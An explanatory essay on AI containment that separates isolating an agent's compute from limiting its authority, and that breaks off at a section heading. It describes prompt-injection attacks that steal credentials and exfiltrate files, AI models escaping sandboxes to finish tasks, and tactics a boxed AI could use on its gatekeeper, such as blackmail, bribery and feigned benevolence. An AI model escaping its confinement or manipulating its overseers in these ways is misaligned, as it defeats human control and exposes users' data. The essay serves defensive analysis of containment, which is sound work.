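# Isolating compute and isolating authority in AI containment

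## Where an AI runs and what it can bring about

AI containment means limiting the harm an AI can do by restricting its surroundings, whatever its goals or training. Early writers on AI safety imagined a sealed computer and a person who reads its answers. Today the subject is mostly AI agents, which are language models that run commands, edit files and use online services to finish a task. Compute isolation limits the machine, files, processes and network paths that an agent's code can reach. Authority isolation limits the effects that the agent can cause, wherever its code runs.

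Strong isolation of an AI's compute may come with almost no limits on its authority, and vice versa. An agent on a well-sealed machine can still wipe a company's database if it has a working password and the machine is connected to the database. If an agent is running without confinement on an ordinary laptop, it may be able to do very little unless something on the laptop gives it access to an important account.

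A careful plan for isolating compute can easily leave out authority. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, classifies the isolation of agents under test along three axes: which tools the model may use, how well the host computer resists an escape, and how far the model can interact with outside systems over the network. No axis is specifically for credentials, the passwords and keys that open accounts. An agent can therefore stay within all three limits while using a password that grants too much access, as long as it does so through a permitted tool and connection.

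Meanwhile, companies are giving agents more power. In *How we contain Claude across products*, Anthropic writes that a year earlier it would have refused outright to give Claude enough access to take down an internal company service. Such access is now routine there. The company assesses risk by how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. It says training and safeguards have made failures less likely, while the possible damage keeps growing with the models' abilities and access.

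### The parts of an agent

A language model by itself only produces text. Its weights, the billions of numbers learned in training, are usually stored on servers in a data centre, and other programs use the model by sending text to those servers and getting text back. A developer turns the model into an agent by adding a harness, a program that calls the model and carries out the actions specified in the model's output.

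*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, OpenAI, 2026) describes this cycle for Codex CLI, a coding agent that people run on their own computers. The harness assembles a prompt from the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools, and sends it to the model over the network. The model replies with either a final answer or a tool call, which is structured text that names a tool and its inputs (for example, a shell command that lists the files in a folder). The harness runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and sends everything to the model again. This can happen hundreds of times before the model produces a message for the user.

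The model requests a tool, and the tool carries out the action, so the model itself never opens a file or a network connection during the cycle. Staff at the University of Vermont explain this to users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

A sandbox is a restricted environment in which the agent's code and commands run. Outside services are everything the agent's tools contact beyond the sandbox, such as code hosts, databases, email and payment systems. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, which describes a hosted service for long-running agents, calls the model and its harness the "brain" and the sandboxes and tools the "hands". The harness sends a sandbox a name and an input and gets a string of text back. It needs no information about what kind of machine the sandbox is.

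In many current designs, the sandbox encloses little more than the commands an AI runs. UK AISI's *Sandboxing*, a manual page for its evaluation software, Inspect, describes a design that handles tool calls in the main evaluation process and isolates only the work the tools do, such as running a shell command. Codex is similar. According to Bolin, its sandbox applies only to the built-in shell tool, and tools that a user adds through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting tools to models, have to enforce their own limits.

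Claude Code's built-in sandbox likewise covers only shell commands. Anthropic warns in its documentation that local MCP servers and hooks (scripts triggered at set moments) run with the user's full access. The agent's file tools are also outside the sandbox and follow separate rules, so a sandbox setting that hides a file from shell commands does not stop the built-in Read tool from opening it.

A container or a virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system) can enclose the whole Claude Code process, including hooks and file tools. A sandbox on the user's machine confines much of what the model does there, but it doesn't confine the model itself, because the weights are on a server elsewhere. According to Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment*, prompts and the files Claude reads go to the model's provider with or without a sandbox.

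What gets isolated depends partly on convenience. The first version of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, ran the harness inside a virtual machine along with everything else. Any failure while that machine started up made the product unusable, so Anthropic moved the harness out and left only code execution inside. The engineers judged that this weakened security only minimally, because the virtual machine still controls which files and network addresses the agent's code can reach. That seems right about compute, but it doesn't cover what the harness, now on the user's own computer, will do in response to the model's output.

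### Permission and authority

The computer security paper *Paradigm Regained* (Miller and Shapiro, 2003) distinguishes permission from authority, which people tend to conflate as "access". A permission is a direct right to perform an operation on a resource, such as reading a particular file. Authority covers everything a program can cause, whether through its own permissions or through other programs that respond to it.

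In their example, a program called Alice has permission to read a file and to send messages to another program, Bob, which has no permission to read the file. If Alice's code sends Bob copies of the file, Bob has authority to read it, although a list of Bob's permissions would not show this. Bob's authority depends on both the arrangement of permissions and Alice's behavior. If a programmer rewrites Alice to stop sending the copies, Bob loses that authority even though no permissions have changed.

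People fit into the scheme as well. Miller and Shapiro treat a human user, together with the files and programs that user commands, as in effect one more participant in the system. This matters a great deal for AI agents, which can write to a colleague and ask for something. If the colleague reliably does what the message requests, the result belongs to the agent's authority. (The definition does leave something out: it counts only influence that travels over the system's legitimate channels, and sets hidden ones aside.)

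Because authority depends on behaviour, nobody can in general calculate exactly how much a program will end up with, but an analyst can put an upper bound on it. The cautious method is to draw every program and resource as a point and every permission as an arrow, assume that each program does the worst its permissions allow, and count everything that the arrows connect. This can reliably show that a program cannot cause an effect, but otherwise it shows only that the program might. The analyst can get a tighter bound by taking into account what some of the programs are known to do. For example, if the only link between two programs is a filter that passes only numbers, an analyst who has read the filter's code can rule out effects that the arrows alone would allow.

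Miller and Shapiro complained that thirty years of formal work had used only the cautious method, which effectively treats every program as hostile, and that researchers had therefore "proved" impossible some protections that programmers had already built. They advised combining the two methods by assuming the worst of a possible adversary and relying on a program's behaviour only when there is good reason to think one understands it. In *Permission and Authority Revisited* (2016), Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues proposed formal definitions of both terms and of these bounds, using a small model programming language.

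Under the principle of least privilege, one of the oldest rules in computer security, every program should run with only the privileges its job requires. Miller and Shapiro point out that "privilege" here could mean either permission or authority, and that the difference between the two readings is enormous.

### Credentials and ambient authority

A request reaches an online service as a string of data. A credential is the part of that data, such as a password, cryptographic key or token, that the service accepts as proof of a right to act. Software mostly uses tokens, many of them bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds them.

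*The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) sets out the internet standard for using bearer tokens. A program first gets approval from the resource's owner, then exchanges it for an access token, a string of characters that stands for a certain scope of access over a certain period. The program attaches this string to each request, normally in a header line beginning "Authorization: Bearer", and the service checks that the token is valid and carries out the request. The sender needs no other proof, so anyone holding the token can use it, like a cinema ticket with no name on it. Jones and Hardt therefore advise against putting tokens in web addresses, since addresses tend to end up in logs, and anyone who can read the log can then use the token.

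A sandbox confines running code, but a token is text. If code inside the sandbox can read the token and send text out, a copy will work from any machine that can reach the service, even if the original agent stays confined. Anthropic redesigned Managed Agents for this reason. In the earlier version, code that Claude wrote ran in the same container as the credentials. An attacker could use prompt injection, which means planting text that an AI reads and treats as an instruction. The injected text only had to get Claude to inspect its own environment. Once the attacker had the tokens, they could start new sessions without the original restrictions.

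A credential's power depends on whose account it belongs to. GitHub, a widely used host for software projects, tells customers never to put a key from a personal account into an automated workflow. Such a key gives access to read and change all of that person's repositories (stores of project code), plus every repository the person can reach through an employer. Everyone who can change the repository containing the workflow therefore indirectly gains broad access to the others.

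Often a program does not need to present a credential. In *Capability Myths Demolished*, Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003) use the term ambient authority for power that is "exercised, but not selected" by its user. (They use "authority" more narrowly in that paper, for the ability to access a resource.) To open a file on a Unix computer, for example, a program gives only the file's name. The operating system looks up which account the program runs under and allows or refuses the request accordingly.

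Programs usually have far more authority than they need. A game of Solitaire has to draw in its window, receive clicks and perhaps save a file. As Miller and Shapiro observe, it normally runs with all of its user's authority, so it could search the user's email and sell what it finds without breaking any of the system's rules. A coding agent that a developer starts from an ordinary terminal also has all of the developer's authority, and it can do much more with it than Solitaire can.

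Bearer tokens can become ambient in practice. Miller and colleagues classify a key as not ambient because someone must choose to use it, but developers commonly configure their tools to attach a stored token to every request. The agent's command then names a repository and a branch without specifying the token that grants the power to change them.

### An invented coding agent

The agent described here is invented, with round numbers, so that different mechanisms can face the same case.

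A software company asks a coding agent to fix a bug in one program. For this, the agent needs only one branch of one repository (a branch is a separate line of changes that doesn't affect the main version until someone merges it). The agent's commands run in a flawless virtual machine. No code can escape from it, nothing on the host computer is visible from inside, and its only network connection is to the service that hosts the company's code. The harness runs outside the virtual machine and passes commands into it.

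Inside the virtual machine is a bearer token for the code host. It can read and write 40 repositories, and writing includes merging changes into the main version. In 12 of the 40, a merge sets off a deployment program. This program builds the new code and installs it on the production servers, the machines that customers actually use, with a production credential of its own. No person has to approve. (GitHub lets an organisation withhold such credentials from a workflow until a designated reviewer agrees, but this company has not turned that on.)

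The agent's virtual machine holds no production credential and has no route to a production server. The agent still has authority over 12 production services, because it can merge changes that the deployment program then releases to them. For example, it could write and merge a change that deletes customer records.

| | The task needs | The token directly permits | The agent can bring about |
|---|---|---|---|
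| Repositories changed | one branch of one | 40 | 40 |
| Production services changed | none | none | 12 |

The deployment program does what its owners built it to do. It is a confused deputy, the standard name for a program that is led to use its own power for someone who lacks it. Most companies run automatic tests before they deploy anything, which would lower the figure of 12 if the tests reliably caught harmful changes. However, development teams often keep the tests in the same repository as the code, where this agent could rewrite them. The figure is arguably too low, because developers also download code from the other 28 repositories and run it on their own machines.

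Real products have failed in similar ways. Claude Cowork's sandbox had to allow traffic to Anthropic's own servers, and someone showed that planted instructions could make the agent send a user's files through this opening to an attacker's account. Anthropic writes that the sandbox "worked perfectly". Its engineers concluded that permitting an address also permits the use of every function available there. In *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*, Bhushan (2026) proposes calling such cases "authority failure", to distinguish them from "containment failure", where an agent defeats the barrier itself.

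### Four questions about any mechanism

A mechanism that does well on compute may do nothing for authority, and the reverse. Four questions help to tell which is which:

1. Does it limit where code runs?
2. Does it stop anyone copying a credential?
3. Does it shrink what the AI can cause?
4. Does it still hold if the AI works against it?

Whether an agent can copy a token is a separate question from what it can do with the token. An agent that never sees a token, but can have it attached to any request it likes, has the token's full power for as long as the agent keeps running. Hiding the token is still useful because it prevents that power from being used from elsewhere or after the agent stops. But the invented agent could still reach all 12 production services.

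At least in a simple case, one can count the things an AI can affect. A mechanism might cut the hypothetical agent's reach from 40 repositories to one, or from 12 production services to none. It might also leave the agent with one repository but still able to affect some production services, if that repository is among those that deploy automatically.

Miller and Shapiro's two bounds help determine whether a limit holds against an uncooperative AI. Some limits depend only on how permissions are arranged, or on the behaviour of simple programs outside the AI's control, while others depend on the AI's own conduct. Anthropic similarly distinguishes the environment, which can set a hard boundary, from instructions, classifiers and training, which shape only what a model tends to do. An instruction to touch only the assigned branch may work nearly every time, but it doesn't reduce the agent's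 authority.

An AI can work against a limit without malice. Anthropic's engineers have seen Claude models "helpfully" escape a sandbox to complete a task, and a planted instruction can make an otherwise cooperative model act against its user.

The virtual machine in the invented example limits where the agent's code runs, and because it is assumed to be flawless, it does so however the AI behaves. It does little to protect the token, because any program inside the machine can read it, and the agent could save a copy in one of the 40 repositories for someone else to collect. The machine also removes much of what the agent could have used on a developer's laptop to cause effects elsewhere, such as personal files, email and every network service except one. The agent can still affect the 12 production services, because it can merge code over the one connection that the task requires.

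## The sealed box and the person who reads its answers

The idea of shutting a program in and letting out only its answers is older than AI safety. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considered a customer who runs somebody else's program on private data. Even if the computer stops the program from opening anything the customer has not handed over, the program could still pass the data to the program's owner, and the customer would probably never find out. Lampson called preventing this the confinement problem.

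Lampson sorted the possible leaks into three kinds. Storage channels are places where the program can write and an outsider can read, such as a temporary file. Legitimate channels are outputs the program is supposed to produce. His example is the bill, since the program's owner has to get a copy and the program could encode data in the amount. Covert channels are parts of the system that nobody meant for communication. For example, a program can alternate between heavy calculation and heavy disk use, and another program on the same machine can detect the pattern in the resulting slowdowns. Any effect, however faint, is enough to carry data, though the transfer may be very slow.

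Some storage channels are hard to recognise as storage. On certain systems, a program can't open a file for writing while another program is reading it. A program that can only read files can then send signals by opening and closing them, and Lampson described how to transmit a stream of bits this way with three files.

A program that remembers nothing between runs and calls no other program cannot leak, but it can do very little, since even the operating system counts as another program. Under Lampson's more practical rule, transitivity, any program that a confined program calls must be either confined or trusted. For legitimate and covert channels he proposed masking, where the customer decides in advance what goes into the channel. The system might slow the program down or add pointless disk reads, so that the load looks the same whatever the data. This can use a lot of computing resources.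 A customer who can tolerate some leakage may prefer to cap its rate. A strict format for bills, for instance, limits that channel to a few bits or tens of bits. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, Steven Lipner concluded in a paper two years later that closing storage and legitimate channels adds little overhead, while closing covert channels seems to slow the system unreasonably.

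Miller and Shapiro's definition of authority excludes hidden channels, so anyone assessing a sealed box also needs Lampson's list. But Lampson's rules protect the customer against third parties and let the program tell the customer anything. With a very capable AI, the answers are the main worry. Lampson did mention that the answers might be wrong, and remarked that the customer would then at least have evidence for a claim.

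### A box with one reader

Proposals to "box" an AI would confine a program that may be cleverer than its users. The AI runs on a sealed computer with one text channel to a person, the gatekeeper. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) examined an "oracle AI", which acts only by answering questions, and found that even this narrow design presents considerable challenges. In a paper on "leakproofing" the same year, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy proposed a protocol to stop an AI from hiding messages in its output, a ranking of communication by how much information passes, and a notion of safe questions.

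Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016), in *The AGI Containment Problem*, wrote something closer to an engineering specification. They wanted a container in which researchers could test an AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that matches people at most mental tasks) without yet knowing what it wanted or could do. The container should:

- block every unintended channel, starting with the internet
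- keep the AI from altering its own logs
- shut the AI down if it seems to misbehave
- make every test repeatable
- restore the hardware to a clean state afterwards
- stop parallel tests from signalling to each other

No software available at the time did all of this, and unplugging the network cable takes care of only part of the first item.

The whole list concerns compute and the integrity of the tests. The same paper deals with people separately. Past some level of intelligence, it advises, an untrusted AGI should not have two-way conversations, and past a higher level, staff should treat even its log files with great care. The argument behind this advice goes as follows:

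1. The box is flawless, so the AI affects the outside world only through the text it shows a reader.
2. Someone has to read the text and act on some of it, or there is no point in running the AI.
3. The reader has powers that the AI lacks, such as opening the box, running a program or moving money, and can ask other people to use theirs.
4. What the reader does depends on what the reader reads.
5. Some possible text would lead this reader to use those powers harmfully.
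6. A sufficiently able AI could find that text, and might have a reason to write it.

If all six hold, the AI can only write to one screen. It has almost no permissions, but its authority includes whatever it can get its reader to do. Most of the dispute is about whether any text could get a well-prepared reader to do harm, and whether the AI could find it. Besides pleading for release, the AI could use the tactics that Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) list in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*: feigned benevolence, blackmail, bribery, and answers that subtly change the world until someone lets it out. A reader may also do the damage without opening the box, by running a program that the AI wrote.

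Suppose the company takes away the invented coding agent's token and network connection. The agent now prints a proposed fix, and a developer with access to the same 40 repositories copies it in. The agent's direct permissions fall from 40 repositories to none, but the cautious bound on its authority stays at 40 repositories and 12 production services, because the developer could change them all. Any lower figure depends on what the developer will do. If she only ever pastes the agent's code into the repository with the bug, the agent can affect one repository and at most one production service.

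### The AI-box role-plays

In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, tested the gatekeeper argument on people who rejected it. He played the AI and the other person played the gatekeeper, in a private text chat of at least two hours. Yudkowsky agreed to pay the gatekeeper $10 in the first game and $20 in the second if he had not been let out by the end. Both gatekeepers let him out. He later played three more games for higher stakes, won the first and lost the other two, and then stopped.

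Yudkowsky wrote the rules down after the second game. The AI player may not offer real money or make real threats. The gatekeeper has to keep talking for the agreed time but can resist in any way, including by just saying no. Neither player may ever reveal what they said. Other people have since played, including Tuxedage, who found the original rules lacking and wrote a modified set in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*.

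These games are weak evidence, and Yudkowsky himself called the results anecdotal. There were few games, he chose his opponents, and outsiders can't check the conversations. A gatekeeper with ten dollars at stake may also behave differently from one who believes the world may be at stake. On the other hand, a human played the AI and had only a couple of hours to persuade the gatekeeper. The games are evidence against the claim that nothing anyone types could persuade a person who has resolved to refuse, but we can't use them to estimate how often a trained gatekeeper would give in to a real AI.

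The rules also exclude most of what a boxed AI might achieve. The AI player wins only if the gatekeeper knowingly and voluntarily lets the AI go. Getting the gatekeeper to accept the blueprint of a dangerous machine doesn't count, and neither does getting a limited internet connection that a real AI could obviously use to escape. A gatekeeper could therefore win the game after giving the AI a great deal of authority.

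### Training, pairing and restricting readers

One reply is that a laboratory can choose its gatekeepers better than a chat room can. In *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017) partly agree. Only a handful of people need to deal with a boxed AI, so the laboratory can screen and train them more carefully than a company can screen and train a large workforce. But they would face extremely clever trickery under stress, and one of them might release the AI on purpose for ideological reasons. The AI might also reach people with no training, for instance through messages hidden in images, and a request to plug something in can look harmless to someone who doesn't know what it does. At the time of the paper, nobody had explored countermeasures to the tactics that the role-plays suggested.

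Training changes how a reader is likely to behave, but not what the reader has the power to do. Pairing readers can do more if a machine enforces it. If a lock needs two keys, an AI that wins over one reader still can't get out. However, both readers may see the same text and fall for the same trick. It helps if the second reader stays out of the conversation and judges only from a transcript, and it helps more if the AI doesn't know this reader exists. The lock also protects only what is behind it, so it can't stop either reader from running the AI's code on a laptop at home.

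Restricting what the reader can do lowers the cautious bound. If the developer who reads the boxed coding agent's output can write to only one repository, the bound drops from 40 repositories to one, plus whatever she can get colleagues to do. The bound can't reach zero while the AI remains useful, because the AI's answers are useful only if someone acts on them.

### Ten bits

The alternative is to restrict the text. Armstrong and O'Rourke's low-bandwidth oracle can only choose from a fixed list of answers that people have already checked for anything that might lead to the oracle's release.

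Suppose the company wants to know which of the last 1,024 changes to its program introduced the bug. The AI outputs a number from 1 to 1,024, which carries at most 10 bits of information because 1,024 is 2 to the power of 10. A page of 3,000 characters, each any of 95 printable characters, can carry nearly 20,000 bits, and nobody could read all the possible pages in advance. With only 1,024 possible answers, people can decide in advance how to respond to each. If they respond to "change 700" by testing the program with and without that change, the worst the AI can do is waste a developer's time, whatever its goals.

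The number of bits limits how many outcomes the AI can choose between, but not how bad they are. If the company had agreed to install whichever of 1,024 code changes the AI named, the AI could have used the same 10 bits to choose the most harmful one. Even a one-bit answer is too much if "yes" launches a missile. So this design's safety comes at least as much from the fixed responses as from the narrow channel.

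Restricting the AI to a list of answers makes it much less useful. It can point to the faulty change, but it can't explain the fault or write the repair. It can't report that two changes cause the bug together unless someone put that answer on the list. The design suits questions where people can write a list that includes the right answer without knowing which one it is. Babcock and colleagues accept that limiting an AI to a few multiple-choice questions would keep it from talking its way out, but they judge that this would severely hamper its usefulness and make it much harder to develop and study.

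Small messages also add up. After a hundred answers of this size, the AI has sent 1,000 bits, about as much as 150 characters of free text. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore require that the AI care only about the reward for its next answer, so it has no reason to spread a plan over many answers. A simple program outside the box can restrict the AI to a list of allowed answers, but checking that the AI's goals are this short-sighted is much harder.

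They also consider what happens if people trust only messages of up to 5 bits. Two oracles could each give half the answer, since 32 times 32 is 1,024, but they might collude by each sending half of a message that is dangerous only as a whole. Splitting the answer is safe if people can check the first half, reward the first oracle and shut it down before they consult the second. Many questions can't be divided this way, but the bug hunt can. One oracle names a block of 32 consecutive changes, and a developer tests the program as it stood just before and just after that block. If only the later version has the bug, the company asks the other oracle which of the 32 changes is to blame.

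Covert channels can carry information beyond the counted bits of an answer. If the AI can choose the second at which it answers, within a window of about 17 minutes, the timing carries another 10 bits. Releasing every answer at a fixed time closes that channel, which is an easy case of Lampson's masking.

Some questions suit a low-bandwidth oracle badly even when every answer looks harmless. Armstrong and O'Rourke imagine asking which of a list of companies will have the best-performing stock next week. The reward for naming company *o* is

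R(o) = (|L| − r(o)) / (|L| − 1),

where |L| is the number of companies and r(o) is the rank of company *o* at the end of the week. With 1,024 companies, naming the best performer earns 1 and naming the worst earns 0. But investors who hear the answer may buy the stock, so the AI could do well by naming a company that its own answer will push to the top. The best questions are those where the right answer would have been right even if the AI had kept silent.

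### Taking away the motive

Armstrong and O'Rourke's counterfactual oracle can write answers of any length. The design is meant to remove the AI's reason to manipulate whoever reads them, rather than to narrow the channel.

Before each answer, a random process decides whether to hide the answer from everyone, which they call an erasure event. This happens with some small probability. If there is no erasure, the system shuts the AI down with a reward of zero, and only then do people read the answer. If there is an erasure, nobody ever reads it. An automatic system waits to see what happens in the world and scores the prediction. The reward is

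R = I × S(F, o),

where I is 1 for an erasure and 0 otherwise, F is the quantity in question, *o* is the AI's prediction, and S is a proper scoring rule, meaning a score whose expected value is highest when the prediction equals the expected value of F. A common choice is −(F − o)², the squared error with a minus sign.

The AI gets no reward when people see its answer, so it gains nothing by manipulating them. It is rewarded only when nobody reads the answer, and an unread answer can't influence F. Its best policy is therefore to report what F would be on average if the answer stayed hidden. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) makes the same point with a causal diagram. The actual state of the world has no influence on the AI's reward, so the AI has no incentive to influence that state.

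Armstrong and O'Rourke tried this with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody saw the prediction, a company's profit was a fixed number. If people did see it, the profit became 70% of that number plus 60% of the prediction. For example, a company that would have earned 6 earned 7.8 if the published prediction was 6. The network learned only from erased episodes, in which nobody saw its prediction. Its error on those went to zero, but its error on published predictions did not, because it predicted what profits would be if nobody read the prediction.

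Sometimes that is the right world to ask about. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) gives the example of someone who asks about future risks and wants a prediction that stops being true once people act on it. It also describes a variant in which erasures happen only in the AI's planning model of the world, so no real answer is lost. In the original design, people must also resist asking a second oracle the same question after an erasure. If the first oracle predicts that they will, its answer will describe a world in which they have read the second oracle's answer. The questions must also be ones that a machine can score. To score an answer about whether a medical treatment works, someone has to run the trial whenever an erasure occurs.

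This design doesn't change the AI's authority. The reader still sees pages of free text, which can influence their actions as much as before. Armstrong and O'Rourke assume the worst about the AI's intelligence, but they also assume that it pursues exactly the reward they specify. If training has produced an AI that pursues a different goal, the erasures don't protect anyone. The fixed list of answers doesn't depend on that assumption, at least for a single question.

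### The computability argument

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) argues that total containment is impossible in principle. The argument starts from the halting problem. Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no procedure can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop.

No procedure can tell, for every program and input, whether running the program would harm people. For any program T, one could write a new program that runs T in isolation and then does something harmful. The new program does harm exactly when T stops, so a procedure that could always detect harm could also tell whether any program stops. Turing showed that no procedure can do this.

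This result rules out less than the paper's title suggests. In the paper, containing an AI means blocking it when it would do harm and allowing it to act otherwise. A guard that blocks everything it can't prove safe would fail this definition because it would also block some harmless programs, but it would never let a harmful one through. Alfonseca and colleagues also say that approximate solutions remain possible, with an error rate that can be made very small but not zero.

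In *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge objected that the theorem concerns arbitrary programs, while engineers need to know about particular ones. Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. Alfonseca and colleagues had tried to preempt this objection by assuming that a superintelligence could run any program as part of its own workings. CSER replies that designers could build one that doesn't. I think that reply fits an oracle better than a coding agent, whose job is to write and run new programs. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (Fox, 2024) reaches a related conclusion more formally, finding that the general theorem behind such results can't always settle whether one can decide that a machine is "contained".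 This removes a proof of impossibility but doesn't provide a method for deciding whether a machine is contained.

The theorem matters even less for a system with few outputs. Suppose the AI with 1,024 answers also has a deadline, after which the box shows a blank. Nobody needs to predict what the program inside will do, or even whether it will stop, because people outside will see one of 1,025 things. They still have to judge whether acting on each of them is safe, and they could get that wrong, but it is an ordinary question about a finite list. The proof also assumes that the AI's programming language includes an operation that harms humans. It is therefore about predicting whether an AI will use harmful authority it already has, but a designer can try to remove that authority.

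Still, boxing is not a lasting answer. Yampolskiy's 2012 paper held that nobody should ever let an AI out of the box, and *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2022) uses arguments from several fields to conclude that people cannot fully control advanced AI. Babcock and colleagues present containment as a temporary tool for testing an AI while researchers look for other ways to make it safe.

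### From oracles to agents

Most of the assumptions behind the box don't hold for tool-using agents. The most obvious is the ban on internet access, since a coding agent could hardly work offline if its code is on an online service. The larger change is that an agent's text mostly goes to a harness that runs any permitted tool call, rather than to a person who may hesitate, as an oracle's does. An agent's text can therefore lead to action without the clever AI and persuadable human that the gatekeeper argument required.

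The AI's input has changed as well. Babcock and colleagues could assume that researchers control all the information the AI learns from, and they suggested withholding books on psychology and details of the container. Agents read web pages, emails and other people's code, which exposes them to prompt injection. The box, which was meant to protect people from the AI, did not have to guard against this. Agents also don't start afresh with each question, since they can leave files in a repository for a later session to find.

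Babcock and colleagues expected something like this. They called a measure "heavy" if it severely hampers the AI's usefulness, as restricting it to a short list of answers does, and predicted that developers in a competitive race would not accept such measures. They called virtual machines, firewalls and software sandboxes "light", and thought these were unlikely to be enough for a superintelligence. Today's agent sandboxes are built mostly from these light measures.

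Lampson's transitivity rule still applies to agents, if we read it as covering effects as well as leaks. When the example agent merges a change, it in effect calls the deployment program. Under the rule, the company would have to confine that program as tightly as the agent or have good reason to trust it not to carry out harmful requests, and in the example the company has done neither.

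## Containers, virtual machines and file boundaries

The sandboxes and virtual machines that confine agents' code today differ mainly in how directly that code can interact with the host, the computer it runs on. Every operating system has a kernel, a core program with full control of the machine. Other programs can calculate on their own, but to open a file or use the network they have to make a system call, which is a request to the kernel. If the kernel mishandles one of these calls, the program that made it may be able to take over the whole machine.

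### From process sandboxes to virtual machines

In a process sandbox, the agent's command runs as an ordinary program on the host, and the host's kernel refuses some of its requests for files or network connections. macOS has a built-in framework for this called Seatbelt. On Linux, Claude Code uses bubblewrap, which gives a program its own restricted view of the files and the network. According to its developers, bubblewrap is a toolkit rather than a finished sandbox, and the protection depends entirely on the arguments passed to it.

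By default, commands in Claude Code's sandbox can write only to the project folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user has added, but they can read nearly everything on the computer, including files that hold credentials. Users have to turn the sandbox on, and if it can't start, Claude Code by default runs the commands without it. Many people probably don't use a sandbox. In an informal survey of 68 coding-agent users reported in *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026), fewer than 40% ran their agents in one, though Prasakis recruited mostly through his own network and university forums.

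A container gives a program its own file system and list of processes, so the program sees only the host files that someone has chosen to share. But its system calls still go to the host's kernel, so one kernel vulnerability is enough for the program to escape. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) therefore recommends stronger isolation for agents that run generated code.

gVisor puts a second kernel in between. Its main component, the Sentry, is an ordinary program that reimplements much of Linux and handles every system call from the sandboxed code. If the code asks for its process number, for example, the Sentry looks it up in a table of its own without involving the host's kernel. When a request does need something from the host, the Sentry makes a separate call from a short permitted list. According to gVisor's developers, an attacker would have to exploit both the Sentry and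 the host's kernel, which share no code. The drawbacks are that programs can't use Linux features that gVisor lacks, and that those making many system calls slow down.

A virtual machine has its own complete kernel. An agent that takes over this kernel can still be confined, because a program called the hypervisor controls access to the host. The virtual machine and the host still share the physical processor and memory, and the code that imitates disks and network cards. gVisor's developers call virtual machines the gold standard of isolation, but in gVisor's *Security Model* they add that this supporting code can be more complex than a simple system call and often runs without a sandbox. Neither gVisor nor a virtual machine by itself stops a program from inferring another program's data from how the shared processor behaves. This kind of leak is a hardware version of Lampson's covert channels.

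*Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) lists rough startup times for the four layers. Startup time matters because an agent may run dozens of short commands a minute.

| Layer | What handles the agent's system calls | What an escape requires | Startup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process sandbox (bubblewrap) | the host's kernel, with restrictions | a gap in the rules or a flaw in the host's kernel | 30 ms |
| Container (Docker) | the host's kernel, with restrictions | a gap in the setup or a flaw in the host's kernel | 300 ms |
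| gVisor | the Sentry | flaws in both the Sentry and the host's kernel | 200 ms |
| Small virtual machine (Firecracker) | the virtual machine's own kernel | a flaw in the hypervisor or its supporting code | 100 ms |

The order of strength is approximate. Prasakis accepts that containers are weaker than small virtual machines, but he says this is harder to establish for Seatbelt and that the answer depends on the threats considered.

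An escape puts the agent on the host, so the damage depends largely on what else is there. A developer's laptop may hold personal files and the keys to a dozen services, while a shared server may hold other customers' work. Process sandboxes can also fail without an escape if whoever wrote the rules forgot to hide a folder.

### Anthropic's three designs

Anthropic uses a different isolation layer for each of its main agent products. In claude.ai, the company's chat service, Claude runs code in a gVisor container on Anthropic's servers, with files that last only for the session. None of this code runs on the user's computer, so the container is meant to protect Anthropic's systems and isolate customers from one another.

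Claude Code runs on the user's machine. At first it could read files freely but had to ask before it changed a file, ran a command or used the network. Users approved about 93% of these requests, and Anthropic found that they paid less attention to each one as the number grew. Anthropic then added the process sandbox, in which most commands can run without approval. Its announcement, *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), argues that such a sandbox must limit access to both files and the network. A hijacked agent with open network access could send out any file it can read, and one with open file access could tamper with the system and regain network access.

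In Anthropic's internal use, sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84%. This figure measures interruptions, not harm prevented, and is relevant to safety only if people read the remaining prompts more carefully than they would have read the full set.

Anthropic gave Claude Cowork a full virtual machine because it doesn't expect the product's users, who are office workers, to judge shell commands. The machine can access a settings folder and whatever folder the user selects, which can be read-only, writable, or writable without deletion. In the original version, nothing outside the virtual machine could grant the agent an exception. Claude Code has a component outside its sandbox that can grant such exceptions. If a command fails in the sandbox, Claude may retry it outside, and depending on the settings, the user, a second model or nobody reviews the retry. Organisations can turn off these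 retries.

Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outsiders reported three flaws in Claude Code that let a downloaded project run code before the user had agreed to trust it. Claude Code read the project's settings at startup, before asking the user whether to trust the project. In response, Anthropic changed Claude Code to read the settings only after the user has answered.

In February 2026, during an internal exercise, a researcher persuaded an employee to start Claude Code with a harmful prompt. In 24 of 25 runs, Claude read the employee's cloud credentials and sent them to an outside address. Training did little to prevent this because the instruction came from the user, and Anthropic says a human contractor would have followed the same script. It concludes that only the environment could have helped, by blocking the outside address and keeping the credentials file out of reach. By default,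 the Claude Code sandbox blocks the address unless someone approves it, but leaves the credentials file readable.

The virtual machine caused a different problem for Cowork's business customers, because the security software they install to watch for attacks couldn't monitor activity inside it. Administrators can now retrieve event logs afterwards, but Anthropic admits this is not the same as live monitoring.

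Anthropic reports that across all these products, the standard components were dependable and the failures occurred in the parts it had built itself. Fadilpašić (2026), however, later reported in *It's not just OpenAI models escaping and running riot* (July) that researchers had shown Cowork breaking out and reaching files on a Mac, and that Anthropic had only partially mitigated the problem.

### What Docker's sandbox protects

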